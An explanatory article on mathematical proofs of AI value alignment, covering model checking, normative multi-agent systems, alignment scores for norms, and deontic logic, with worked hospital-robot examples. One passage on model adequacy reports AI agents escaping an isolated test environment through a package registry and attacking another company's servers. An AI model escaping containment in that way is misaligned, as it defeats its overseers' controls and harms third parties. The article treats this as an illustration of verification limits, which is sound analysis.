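# Proofs of value alignment: what they could guarantee and what they assume

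## What an alignment proof says and what it takes as given

A proof of value alignment is a mathematical argument that an artificial intelligence (AI) system will conform to a formal statement of human values or norms. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people want. Most alignment work is empirical. Developers train a system, test it and correct what goes wrong. The conclusion of a proof would hold for every situation in a mathematically defined range, including those no tester thought of.

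The idea of proving alignment comes from program verification, a branch of computer science that took shape in the 1960s, in which researchers prove that a program meets a written description of what it should do. In the 1980s computer scientists began to extend it to systems that involve chance. Some researchers who want proofs about human values write the values down as norms, meaning rules that oblige, forbid or permit some behaviour, and work out which norms a society of agents should have. Others check automatically whether a single agent's behaviour complies with given norms. A more recent programme, guaranteed safe AI, requires a world model, a specification and a verifier. The theorems differ in detail but have a common form, and all of them are about mathematical models, so someone still has to give reasons for thinking that the models fit reality.

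### The general form of the theorem

The theorem connects three formal objects. A *world model*, W, describes the agent's surroundings mathematically and fixes what can follow from each of its actions. An *agent model*, A, describes the AI system. It may be a table of actions, a program, or just the assumption that the system acts optimally. A *specification*, S, is the formal statement that the proof shows to hold, such as a rule or a limit on a probability. The theorem then takes one of two forms:

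- In W, A satisfies S in every run.
- In W, A violates S with probability at most p.

A run is one possible history of the agent and its surroundings. The second form suits settings where chance plays a part, because the claim that nothing ever goes wrong would usually be false there.

Human values enter the theorem only through S, or through whatever formal object the author derives S from, such as a set of norms, a reward function, or a preference ordering over outcomes. That object is the *value model*.

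*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general version. The specification is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of an agent's behaviour with a world model, and the guarantee is that this number lies in a permitted range. A program or procedure called a *verifier* computes or estimates the number. The world model may return a set of probability distributions for an action instead of a single one, so a modeller who cannot predict how a nurse will behave can include everything the nurse might do and require the guarantee to hold for all of it. A bound is *sound*, in the paper's sense, if the true probability of failure never exceeds it. For a proof, the "true probability" is the probability within the world model.

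### A hospital robot

Suppose a robot carries medicines around a hospital and makes 100 trips a shift. On each trip it can take a long route through service corridors or a short one through a busy ward. The specification allows at most a 0.01 chance that the robot hits a patient during a shift. According to the world model, the chance of a collision is 0.00005 per trip on the long route and 0.001 per trip on the short one.

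This is a small *Markov decision process*, the standard model of choice under uncertainty. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines it as a finite set of states with a starting state, a finite set of actions, and a table of the probabilities of the next state for each state and each action available there. Labels mark the states that matter, and a modeller can attach rewards or costs. In the hospital, the states are the number of trips completed without a collision, from 0 to 100, plus one state labelled "collision". If the robot has completed 40 trips and takes the long route, it moves to "collision" with probability 0.00005 and to 41 with probability 0.99995. The earlier trips affect these probabilities only through their count.

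A *policy*, such as "always take the long route", is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. More complex policies can consult the whole history or choose at random. Once someone picks a policy, only chance remains in the model, so every event has a definite probability.

The specification can be written in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or with a given probability over time. Its operators include G for "always" and F for "eventually", both of which can take a limit on the number of steps, and P, which compares a probability with a bound. The hospital's specification is written P≤0.01 [F≤100 collision], which means that the probability of a collision within 100 steps is at most 0.01.

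*Model checking* is an automatic check that every possible run of a model satisfies such a formula, or satisfies it with a stated probability. Programs for this are mature. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, survey uses that run from airbags and pacemakers to robots that work near people, and mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol whose models had more than ten billion states. The hospital robot has 102 states, and a pocket calculator will do. If the robot always takes the long route, it gets through the shift without a collision with probability 0.99995^100, so the chance of at least one collision is

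1 − 0.99995^100 ≈ 0.005.

That is half of what the specification allows, and the proof goes through. For the short route the same sum gives

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095,

or roughly one bad shift in ten. That policy fails.

A policy can also mix the two routes. A robot that takes the short route five times and the long route 95 times has a collision chance of about 0.0097, which still passes. A sixth short trip raises the chance to about 0.0106, which fails. So more than one policy meets the specification, and it does not specify which of them people would prefer.

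Kwiatkowska and colleagues distinguish between asking whether *every* policy satisfies the formula and asking whether *some* policy does. In the hospital, always taking the long route satisfies it, but not every policy does, because the short route isn't safe enough. If both routes were safe enough, the guarantee would hold whatever the robot chose, and nobody would need to know its policy. Because they aren't, the theorem covers a robot that always takes the long route, and whether the actual robot does so has to be established separately.

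A proof can also cover far more runs than anyone could list. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to find an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, that no single step destroys, and that rules out a violation. Each of these conditions concerns one state or one step, but together they rule out a violation in runs of any length. In the hospital proof, the invariant can be that after n long trips the chance of a collision so far is at most n × 0.00005. This holds at n = 0, each further trip adds at most 0.00005, and at n = 100 the bound is 0.005. The proof still works if the model is changed so that trouble on one trip makes trouble on the next more likely, provided that the overall chance of a collision on each trip stays within 0.00005.

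### Bad things that never happen and good things that must

In the verification literature, a *safety property* states that something bad never happens, for example "the robot never enters the operating theatre". Kang and Kim explain that if the bad thing does happen, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can undo it. A finite stretch of behaviour is therefore enough to refute a safety property.

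Computer scientists call a requirement that something good eventually happens a *liveness* property. No finite record can refute "the robot eventually delivers the medicine", since the delivery might still come. In practice people want a deadline, and a finite record can show that the robot missed it. Jackson (1997) includes the deadline from the outset, writing in the software engineering paper *The meaning of requirements* that a description of what a machine must do should come down to statements of the form "whenever this condition holds, cause that event within time t" and "whenever this condition holds, do not permit that event".

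An alignment proof usually needs both kinds. A robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies the collision limit because it hits nobody. The base case avoids this problem only because its model includes the 100 trips. If the robot could refuse trips, the specification would need a second clause about deliveries. "Safety" also often has a looser meaning in this literature. Dalrymple and colleagues use it for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form.

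The hospital's limit of "at most 0.01" is a claim about probability, so one collision in one shift does not refute it. Several collisions in the first ten shifts would be a strong reason to doubt one of the theorem's premises, but they would not refute the theorem itself, since the arithmetic is right.

### From the theorem to the ward

The hospital wants the machine in its corridors to act in line with what patients and staff value, but the theorem is only about W, A and S. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) pointed out that in program verification generally, a so-called proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are compatible. He wanted his colleagues to drop the word "correctness" and call the result "relative consistency".

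Further premises join the two claims, and Jackson uses a lift to show how. The customer wants the car to stop at a floor, but the controller has no access to the car's position. It can only switch a motor and read a sensor. Two facts about the lift connect these to the car's position. The sensor at a floor turns on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below that floor, and the car coasts a further 8 inches after the motor stops. Given those facts, a controller that cuts the motor when the sensor turns on leaves the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is good enough. If the brake wears and the car coasts for 12 inches, the controller behaves exactly as before, but the car stops above the floor and the passengers have to step down. In Jackson's scheme, the facts about the environment and the behaviour of the machine together entail the requirement. In an alignment proof, the world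 model supplies the facts, the agent model supplies the behaviour, and S is the requirement.

Kang and Kim list four conditions under which a safety proof accepted by a verifier guarantees that the deployed system is safe. The guarantee depends on all four, but the proof doesn't establish any of them. Kang and Kim write about computer security, so the second column below applies their conditions to alignment.

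| Condition in Kang and Kim | Part of an alignment proof | Premise in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier is sound | Verifier | The checker accepts only real proofs |
| The theory is consistent | Logic | The axioms behind the arithmetic do not lead to a contradiction |
| The definitions are adequate | Value model | "At most a 0.01 chance of a collision per shift" expresses what people want of the robot |
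| The link between model and deployed system is adequate | World model and agent model | A long trip carries a real collision chance of at most 0.00005, and the robot really takes the long route every time |

If the verifier is unsound, there may be no theorem at all. This is a real possibility, since developers fixed several soundness bugs in the proof checker Lean in 2026. The theory used in the proof must also be consistent. For a claim that something never happens, Kang and Kim show that consistency is enough, even if the theory also proves some false statements. Suppose the theory proved "no run ever violates S" and the claim were false. Then some run would violate S after finitely many steps. A finite calculation could confirm this, and a theory with basic arithmetic can prove the result of any such calculation. The theory would then prove both the claim and its negation, which a consistent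 theory cannot do.

If the first two conditions hold, the theorem is true of the models. The third connects the formal statement to what people meant. In Smith's example, a programmer wants a program that factors numbers, and specifies that, given C, it must produce A and B with A × B = C. The proof succeeds, but when the programmer enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, the program returns 1 and 14. After the specification is revised to exclude 1, the next program returns −1 and −14. Both programs meet their specifications. In the hospital, someone has to decide whether a wheel brushing a slipper counts as a collision. Jackson noticed the same difficulty with cars. People can be unsure whether one car has hit another, but never whether someone has hit a key on a keyboard. S can also leave out things people care about. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) states that a formal certificate establishes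 only the properties that its specification expresses, under its stated assumptions. For example, a robot within the collision limit may still block a doorway during an emergency.

The fourth condition connects the theorem to the real world. Kang and Kim call this link a *schema*. It determines which facts of the world the model's symbols represent. Their example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's engineers had tested the environment assuming that its package registry was a channel for fetching software, but the registry could also be made to send requests of its own, and the agents got out that way. Nobody had proved the environment safe. Kang and Kim point out that even if someone had written a proof for the engineers' model, the proof would have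 been valid and the agents would still have escaped. Smith gives an older example. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the risen moon, which the designers had not included in their model.

An inexact model can be adequate if it errs in the right direction. An *over-approximation* allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more, so whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. For the robot, overestimating the collision chance is harmless. Some underestimation is acceptable too. If the true chance were 0.0001 per trip, twice the figure in the model, a shift on the long route would still carry a risk just under 0.01.

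Kang and Kim's fourth condition becomes two premises in an alignment proof because the surroundings and the agent can each differ from their descriptions. The corridor may be more crowded than it is in the model, or the robot may turn into the ward when it is running late. The line between the third and fourth conditions is not perfectly sharp. Kang and Kim treat deciding which real events are violations as part of the schema, and in the hospital that question overlaps with the question of what people mean by a collision.

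The conditions also differ in how anyone could know that they hold. The first two are mathematical statements, and every proof in the same formal system relies on them, so many people have reason to test them. No derivation inside the formal system can show that the schema is wrong; someone has to compare the model with the deployed system, and repeat this for each new system. Kang and Kim think that definitions, like the verifier and the theory, can serve many proofs. That is plausible for "collision" but much less so for "good care". If software engineering is a guide, the later conditions are more likely to cause trouble than the logic. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

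*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) states such premises openly. It presents a safety theorem for an AI system that makes predictions. The guarantee is relative to a Bayesian posterior (the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from a given starting point and the available data), not to the true state of the world. The argument covers only harm from goals the predictor may implicitly have. It does not cover misuse by people or honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, and the paper leaves open whether the guarantee holds when several such predictors interact.

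## Writing values as norms for a society of agents

The hospital robot has one owner, who can choose its policy. An online marketplace brings together agents from many makers, and the people who run it usually cannot look inside the agents but can still set rules for them. Montes and Sierra (2022) argue for norms for this reason in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, since building values into an agent's reasoning requires access to its inner workings. In this approach, the value model is a set of norms, or a way of scoring norms, and the result is about the whole society of agents.

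### Norms as forbidden moves

Computer scientists first studied such rules to keep robots out of each other's way. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) examined laws that a designer fixes in advance for mobile robots, so that many programs written by different programmers can coexist. An example would be a rule that every robot keeps to the right of the corridor.

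*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge) models a society as a graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are transitions, each labelled with the agent that causes it. A *normative system* is a set of forbidden arrows. At least one arrow from each state must remain allowed, so that the society always has a lawful way to continue. The designer's objective is a formula in a temporal logic that also includes the symbols A ("on every run") and E ("on some run"). To prove that an obedient society reaches the objective, one deletes the forbidden arrows and checks the formula on the remaining graph. If the formula holds, the normative system is *effective*.

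The graph is the world model here, and the objective is the specification. The agent model assumes only that no agent takes a forbidden arrow, so the theorem covers every program that obeys, whoever wrote it and whatever its aims.

Checking a given normative system takes time polynomial in the size of the graph. Finding one that works is harder, and sometimes none exists. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) describes a supplier who can serve one request at a time and two customers who keep asking for the same item. If the norm forbids serving one of the customers when both are waiting, that customer never gets the item. If it forbids neither, the supplier may still serve only one of them forever. So no fixed set of forbidden moves guarantees that both get served.

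A norm with memory solves the problem because it can require the supplier to take the customers in turn. Taking turns is one of the simplest forms of fairness, but a list of forbidden moves can express it only if the states record whose turn it is. Norms with memory are harder to find, however. For fixed norms, deciding whether an effective system exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method. For norms with memory, Huang and colleagues prove that it is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time.

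### How much disobedience the result survives

Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that the theory of social laws assumed agents would obey, although agents with different designers may have good reason to ignore some laws. Ågotnes and colleagues add that agents may also break laws by accident, such as when a message about the rules is lost, or through malice, such as a computer virus. They therefore ask which agents have to comply.

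If only a group C complies, we delete only its members' forbidden arrows. C is *sufficient* if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, whatever the other agents do. It is *necessary* if the objective can hold only when all its members comply. The *resilience* of a normative system is the largest number k such that the objective still holds when any k agents disobey.

Their example is a computer room with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. The agents take turns picking up or releasing equipment. Under the norm, an agent that holds everything it needs must release it all on its next turn. The objective is for each agent to repeatedly hold everything it needs at once.

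If a ignores the norm, it can keep the printer forever and leave b without one, and b can do the same to a. Compliance by both a and b is therefore necessary. It is not sufficient, because c and d could keep the two scanners and leave b without one. If c or d also complies, the objective holds. Three compliant agents can therefore be enough, but the resilience is 0 because a alone can defeat the objective. If a leaves the room, compliance by any two of the other three agents is sufficient and the resilience is 1. If all four agents need only a PC, the resilience is 2, because two of them can each keep a PC forever while the other two share the third.

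These results hold no matter why an agent disobeys, whether from carelessness or hostility, provided that the graph contains everything the agent can do. The computer room graph doesn't, because Ågotnes and colleagues build some ground rules into it before they consider disobedience, for instance that nobody takes equipment they don't need. If d could take the printer out of spite, a and b would both go without, and the group of a, b and c would no longer be sufficient.

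For objectives about every run, it is enough to check the case in which only the group complies, because further compliance only deletes more arrows and so cannot create a new violation. One has to check larger groups too when the objective is about what remains possible. Suppose a visitor must always have some way out of a building, and a norm forbids the guards to open the side doors at night. The visitor's only way out may depend on a guard who breaks the norm. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete, so here too nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

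The approaches above treat every breach alike. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting breaches by type, so that some disobedience also counts as a sign that the norm needs reform, while trolls are only penalised.

### Scoring a norm by the changes it brings

An objective in temporal logic either holds or fails, and the method does not connect it to a human value. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines a connection that can hold to different degrees.

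They start with a world of states, actions and transitions, and treat a value as a set of preferences between states. For a given person and value v, the number Prf(s, s′), between −1 and 1, is the degree to which the person prefers state s′ to state s as far as v is concerned. A norm changes the transitions. It can do more than forbid them: in one of their examples, a 20% income tax changes the result of receiving a salary, so that the person's money grows by only 80% of it. The *degree of alignment* of norm n with value v is the average preference per step, over all the paths that are possible under the norm:

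Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step s → s′ of every path) / (total number of steps in those paths).

A positive number means that, on average, steps lead to states that are better by the standard of v.

Sierra and colleagues try this on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the other gains nothing. The value is equality. Inequality in a state is the gap between the players' total gains divided by the larger total, and Prf(s, s′) is the inequality in s minus the inequality in s′. One possible norm is a graduated tax, which takes 3 from a gain of 6, 5 from a gain of 9, and nothing from smaller gains.

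A two-round game is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, the first player always cooperates, and the start, when both players have nothing, counts as perfectly equal. There are four paths of two steps each.

| Second player's moves | Final gains, no tax | Sum of preferences | Final gains, graduated tax | Sum of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 12 and 12 | 0 | 6 and 6 | 0 |
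| Cooperate, defect | 6 and 15 | −0.6 | 3 and 7 | −0.571 |
| Defect, cooperate | 6 and 15 | −0.6 | 3 and 7 | −0.571 |
| Defect, defect | 0 and 18 | −1 | 0 and 8 | −1 |
| **Alignment (total / 8)** | | **−0.275** | | **−0.268** |

The graduated tax does slightly better. A flat tax of one third shrinks all gains by the same proportion, so it leaves inequality unchanged and also scores −0.275. Sierra and colleagues got the same ranking from 20,000 sampled games of ten rounds, with the graduated tax first and the other two tied.

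They also tried other definitions of the preference. If the first player simply prefers higher personal gains, the ranking reverses, with no tax first and the graduated tax last. People can also disagree about what a value means outside a game. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, report on uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness meant not asking for more help than one gives. A community that supported older people rejected this definition because the older people mostly ask for help, and took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

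Even with the preferences settled, the average can give odd results. In the table, defecting and then cooperating scores the same as cooperating and then defecting, although the inequality after the first round is very different. Each step contributes the inequality before it minus the inequality after it, so the inequalities at all the states between the first and the last cancel out. With preferences of another form, the intermediate terms may not cancel.

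The measure also records only how much things improve or worsen, not how good they are. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies a variant, which averages within each path before averaging across paths, to a car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. The norm "always drive slowly" keeps the car safe for ever but scores 0 for safety, because nothing improves. "Drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22. The ranking is sensible, but a norm that keeps things uniformly bad could also score 0.

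The equal weighting of paths is a more serious problem. On both hospital routes, a trip can end in two ways, with a collision or without one. If every path counts the same, the two routes have exactly the same alignment with safety, although a collision is 20 times as likely on the short one. Barez and Torr list transition probabilities for their car, but the formula doesn't use them. Sierra and colleagues call equal weights a simplification and suggest giving less probable paths less weight where the probabilities are known. For large worlds, they propose averaging over a random sample of paths, so the result also depends on the sampling method.

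It is also not obvious how to combine several people's preferences. Suppose a norm scores 1 for privacy and −1 for security by Ann's preferences, and the reverse by Ben's. If we average each person's scores over the two values and then take the lower average, the result is 0, because Ann and Ben both average 0. If we first take the lower of their scores for each value and then average, the result is −1, because both values get −1. Sierra and colleagues note that the order doesn't matter if one uses plain averages throughout, but that in general it does.

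Once someone has fixed the preferences, the weights and the aggregation method, the degree of alignment can be calculated. A proof could use "alignment of at least 0.5" as its specification, but it would only establish an average, so some paths could still end in disaster.

### Searching for well-aligned norms

Montes and Sierra start from the values and search for norms that promote them. The designer first chooses the variables that describe a state and writes norms with adjustable parameters, such as a tax rate. For each value v, the designer also writes a function f that grades states from −1 (strongly opposed to the value) to 1 (strongly in favour). The alignment of a normative system N is the expected grade of the state in which a run ends:

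Algn(N, v) = E[f(final state of a random run under N)].

Here the grade is a level, and likely runs count for more than unlikely ones. Intermediate states don't count, although Montes and Sierra mention that one could include them.

The test model is a society of 200 agents whose starting wealth is spread evenly between 0 and 100. At each step the agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to them. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The first norm sets a tax rate for each fifth of the population, from the poorest to the richest, and the second sets the share of the fund that each fifth receives. The third sets the chance of catching an evader, which is at most one half, and the fourth sets the fine.

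The model has two values, equality and fairness. The grade for equality is 1 − 2 × the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same and close to 1 when one person owns everything. The grade for fairness is 2 × the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, minus 1. A combined grade is the product of the two, except that it stays negative if both are negative. Montes and Sierra searched for good parameters with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate tax codes and repeatedly recombines the better ones. They estimated each candidate's alignment from 500 simulated runs of ten steps.

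| Aim of the search | Equality | Fairness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Combined grade | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Highest possible score for the weaker value | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

The tax code for equality lowers the Gini index from about 0.33 to about 0.025. It also makes tax evasion profitable, since on average only 36% of the evaders end up in the poorest fifth, and in a sample run most of them became the richest people in the society. Montes and Sierra call a set of values *compatible to degree d* under a normative system if the system's alignment with each value is at least d. Under the equality code, the two values are compatible only to degree −0.28. The search that produced the last row maximised this degree and reached 0.74.

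The code for the combined grade takes 79% of the wealth of the second-poorest fifth at every step, and 59% from the richest fifth. Most people would hesitate to call that fair, but the fairness grade depends only on where the evaders end up.

Montes and Sierra call these codes optimal but don't prove it. A genetic algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, and they set theirs to stop once a candidate scored above 0.9. The scores are also estimates. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent samples, guarantees with 95% confidence only that an estimate from 500 runs is within about 0.12 of the true average. The actual error is probably smaller, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to favor those whose scores are overestimates. The difference between 0.71 and 0.74 in the equality column may not mean much.

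They do prove a theorem about the credit assigned to each norm. They borrow the *Shapley value* from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. To calculate it for a norm, they add the norms one at a time, note how much the alignment changes when that norm is added, and average this change over all possible orders. Until a norm is added, its parameters have baseline settings: no tax, no chance of catching evaders, no fine, and an equal share of the fund for each fifth. With all four norms at baseline, nobody's wealth changes. The theorem is that the Shapley values add up to the alignment of the whole system minus that of the baseline. The changes in any single order add up to this difference, so their averages do too. For equality, the Shapley values are 0.50 for the tax rates, 0.03 for redistribution, 0.07 for detection and 0.01 for fines. The total is 0.61, which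 is 0.95 minus the baseline's 0.34. For fairness, the value is only 0.19 for the tax rates and between 0.42 and 0.46 for each of the other norms.

Montes and Sierra infer from the figures for equality that collecting the tax accounts for nearly all of the gain and that redistribution hardly matters, but this doesn't follow. The equality code taxes each fifth of the population at between 20% and 35%, and a nearly flat tax does little to relative differences in wealth, as the flat tax in the prisoner's dilemma showed. Inequality falls because the code returns the money in roughly equal shares. But equal shares are also the baseline setting, so "removing" the redistribution norm changes almost nothing. A baseline that gave the whole fund to the richest fifth would also leave everyone's wealth unchanged without taxes, since the fund would be empty, but redistribution would then get far more of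 the credit. The theorem about the total is true for either baseline, but the division of credit depends on which one the designer picks.

A norm with a Shapley value of zero can still affect alignment. Montes and Sierra prove that such a norm has no effect if adding norms never lowers alignment, but they found that this condition holds only for the equality code. In the code for the combined grade, the tax rates get 0.00, but they may raise alignment when norms are added in some orders and lower it in others.

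The results also assume that the ten evaders always evade and the other 190 agents always pay, even at 79%. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to change with the way agents make decisions. The tax scores cover only ten agents who always evade, whereas a resilience of 10, in the sense of Ågotnes and colleagues, would cover anything that any ten agents could do within the model.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

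Montes and Sierra contrast their method with that of Serramià and colleagues, who don't simulate outcomes and instead take as an input how strongly each norm supports each value. A *norm promotion function* calculates this support from moral judgements of actions. For each value, someone grades from −1 to 1 how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is to skip it. The two grades may not both be positive or both negative. In a simple linear version, an obligation to perform the action scores

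(grade for performing − grade for skipping) / 2.

A prohibition scores the negative of this, and a permission scores some fraction of what the obligation would, which the designer chooses.

Suppose the hospital considers a norm that obliges the robot to stop and pick up anything a patient drops. For the value of care, stopping gets 0.8 and driving on gets −0.4, so the obligation scores 0.6. For punctuality, stopping gets −0.5 and driving on gets 0.5, so the obligation scores −0.5. If the hospital gives care twice the weight of punctuality, the total is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the norm is worth having.

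Once every candidate norm has such a total, choosing the best set without conflicts or duplicates is an integer programming problem. Standard software can solve it and prove that no other set scores higher, which the genetic algorithm can't do. But the proof is only about the grades and weights that people put in. The method has no world model, so it needs no premises about sampled paths or about who complies, but it also can't show what will happen if the hospital adopts the norm. The score would stay at 0.7 even if the robot stopped so often that a patient got a medicine too late.

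Adding up a separate score for each norm also leaves out how norms work together. In the tax model, a fine for evaders achieves nothing unless there is some chance of catching them, but the fine would add the same amount to the total either way.

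## Checking an agent's behaviour against its norms

After a hospital has chosen its norms, someone has to check whether a particular robot follows them. A model checker can do this for any norm that can be written as a formula in temporal logic, such as the collision limit. But a temporal formula only describes what happens. "The robot never enters the operating theatre" has the same formula whether it is a rule, a forecast or the result of a locked door. If the robot does enter, the formula is false, but nothing in it marks the robot's behaviour as wrong.

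This does little harm as long as people keep track of which formulas are norms. It becomes a problem when one norm depends on whether the robot has obeyed another, as in "if you are late with a medicine, page the nurse". Reasoning about such rules requires a language in which one can say, without contradiction, that the robot ought to do something and does not do it.

### What one ought to do after breaking a rule

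*Deontic logic* is a formal language for stating what ought to be. O(p) means "it ought to be the case that p". Something is forbidden if its negation is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. O(p) and ¬p ("not p") can both be true, in which case someone has broken a rule.

The traditional version, standard deontic logic, adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic. Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017), in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, list them:

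- If O(p → q), then O(p) → O(q).
- If O(p), then not O(¬p), so obligations never conflict.
- If p is a theorem, so is O(p).

These principles fail for *contrary-to-duty* norms, which apply only after someone has broken another norm. The standard example is the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's 1963 puzzle. In a hospital version, p is "the robot delivers on time" and q is "the robot leaves the nurse alone".

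| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| The robot ought to deliver on time | O(p) |
| It ought to be that if the robot delivers on time, it leaves the nurse alone | O(p → q) |
| If the robot does not deliver on time, it ought to page the nurse | ¬p → O(¬q) |
| The robot does not deliver on time | ¬p |

All four can be true together. But by the first principle, the first two formulas give O(q), so the robot ought to leave the nurse alone. The last two give O(¬q), so it ought to page her. The second principle rules out having both, which is a contradiction. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a verifier that reasoned this way about a late robot could prove any claim, including that the robot is safe.

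Rewriting the sentences doesn't help much. If the rule about lateness becomes O(¬p → ¬q), the contradiction disappears, but the new formula already follows from O(p). So does O(¬p → q), which would require a late robot to leave the nurse alone. Both follow because standard deontic logic evaluates O only in ideal worlds, where everyone does what they ought to. No robot is late in those worlds, so they can't determine what a late robot should do.

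Braga and colleagues propose a different logic, in which norms are neither true nor false and an order of precedence prevents conflicts between them. Other researchers still treat obligations as true or false, but change the conditions that make them true.

### Obligations as what the best policy guarantees

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, study agents that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They use Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic, which builds on the philosopher John Horty's work. Under this logic, roughly, an agent ought to bring about whatever its best course of action guarantees.

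To make this exact, they unroll a Markov decision process into a tree. Each node is a *moment* at which the agent chooses, and each branch is a *history* with a value, the sum of its rewards, in which later rewards count for less. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. The agent *sees to it that* A if A is true in all of those histories. The quality of an action K is the value the agent can expect if it goes on to choose optimally:

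Q(K) = sum, over the moments m′ that can follow K, of Pr(m′) × (the highest Q of any action available at m′).

An action is optimal if no other action at that moment has a higher quality. The agent is obligated to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. For an agent that will follow one policy forever, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a *strategic obligation*, which holds if every optimal strategy guarantees A.

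One of their examples shows how ordinary and strategic obligations differ. An agent chooses between K1 and K2, which has a quality of 7.5. K1 leads to a second choice, between K3 with a quality of 7.0 and K4 with 6.8, so K1 has a quality of 7.0. K2 is optimal, and since B is true in all its histories, the agent ought to see to it that B. If the value of K3's only history rises from 7 to 10, the best strategy becomes K1 followed by K3. This strategy guarantees another statement, A, so the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A. It has no ordinary obligation to do so, because after choosing K1 it could still pick K4, where A can be false.

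A and B can be formulas of temporal logic with probabilities, such as "the chance of ever entering the playground is at most 0.25". The algorithm that checks a strategic obligation has three steps:

1. Find an optimal policy by value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.
2. Delete every move that this policy does not use. Only chance remains in the model.
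3. Pass the result to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, and ask whether the formula is true.

Under the definition, an agent has an obligation only if every optimal strategy meets it, but the algorithm examines only one such strategy. Suppose a reward function makes the hospital robot's two routes equally good. The robot then has no obligation to stay within the collision limit, because always taking the short route is optimal and exceeds the limit. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of the long route, it reports an obligation anyway. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas break ties for simplicity and note that a modified algorithm could check all the optimal strategies.

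The method can handle fairly large models. It was tested on a cart that must balance a pole, modelled as a table of 50,000 states with 15 actions each and over three million transitions. The 20 formulas concerned the pole's angle and the cart's position, for example whether the cart reaches one end of its range with probability at least 0.7. On an old laptop processor, the obligation checks with reported times took 21 to 25 seconds each. Checking whether *some* strategy could guarantee the formula took 47 to 63 seconds, probably because the model checker then had to search the whole table. Fewer than 200,000 transitions are left after step 2. The task has no ethical content, so the experiment is evidence only about speed. It also leaves open whether such a table represents a trained neural network.

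### Agreement between reward and norm

In this logic, the agent's obligations depend on its reward function. Suppose the hospital robot loses one point for every minute of a trip, and the short route saves two minutes but adds 0.00095 to the chance of a collision. If the designer sets the penalty for a collision at 1,000 points, the short route saves 2 points of time and adds an expected loss of 0.95 points from collisions, ignoring the trips that a collision would cut off. The short route is therefore optimal, and the robot has no obligation to keep its collision risk for the shift within 0.01. If the penalty is 10,000 points, the short route adds an expected loss of 9.5 points, so the long route is optimal and the robot has that obligation.

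The two cases have the same patients and corridors and differ only in the penalty. A positive result from the algorithm therefore proves that maximising the reward function satisfies the norm, but not that either is right. If the designer forgot about blocked doorways when writing both, the result can still be positive. A negative result is often more useful, because it shows that at least one of them needs to be re-examined, though not which one.

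The definition also counts incidental features of the best course of action as obligations. If the best route happens to pass the gift shop, the definition implies that the robot ought to pass it.

In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main example, the agent's behaviour conflicts with its norm. A drone has to carry a heart for transplant, which is biohazardous material, across a small grid to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in one of the other three directions. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital square and loses 1 at every other square. The norm requires it to avoid a children's playground with probability at least 0.75. The policy with the highest reward almost always passes over the playground, so under the definition the drone has no obligation to avoid it, and even has a strategic obligation to fly over it with high probability.

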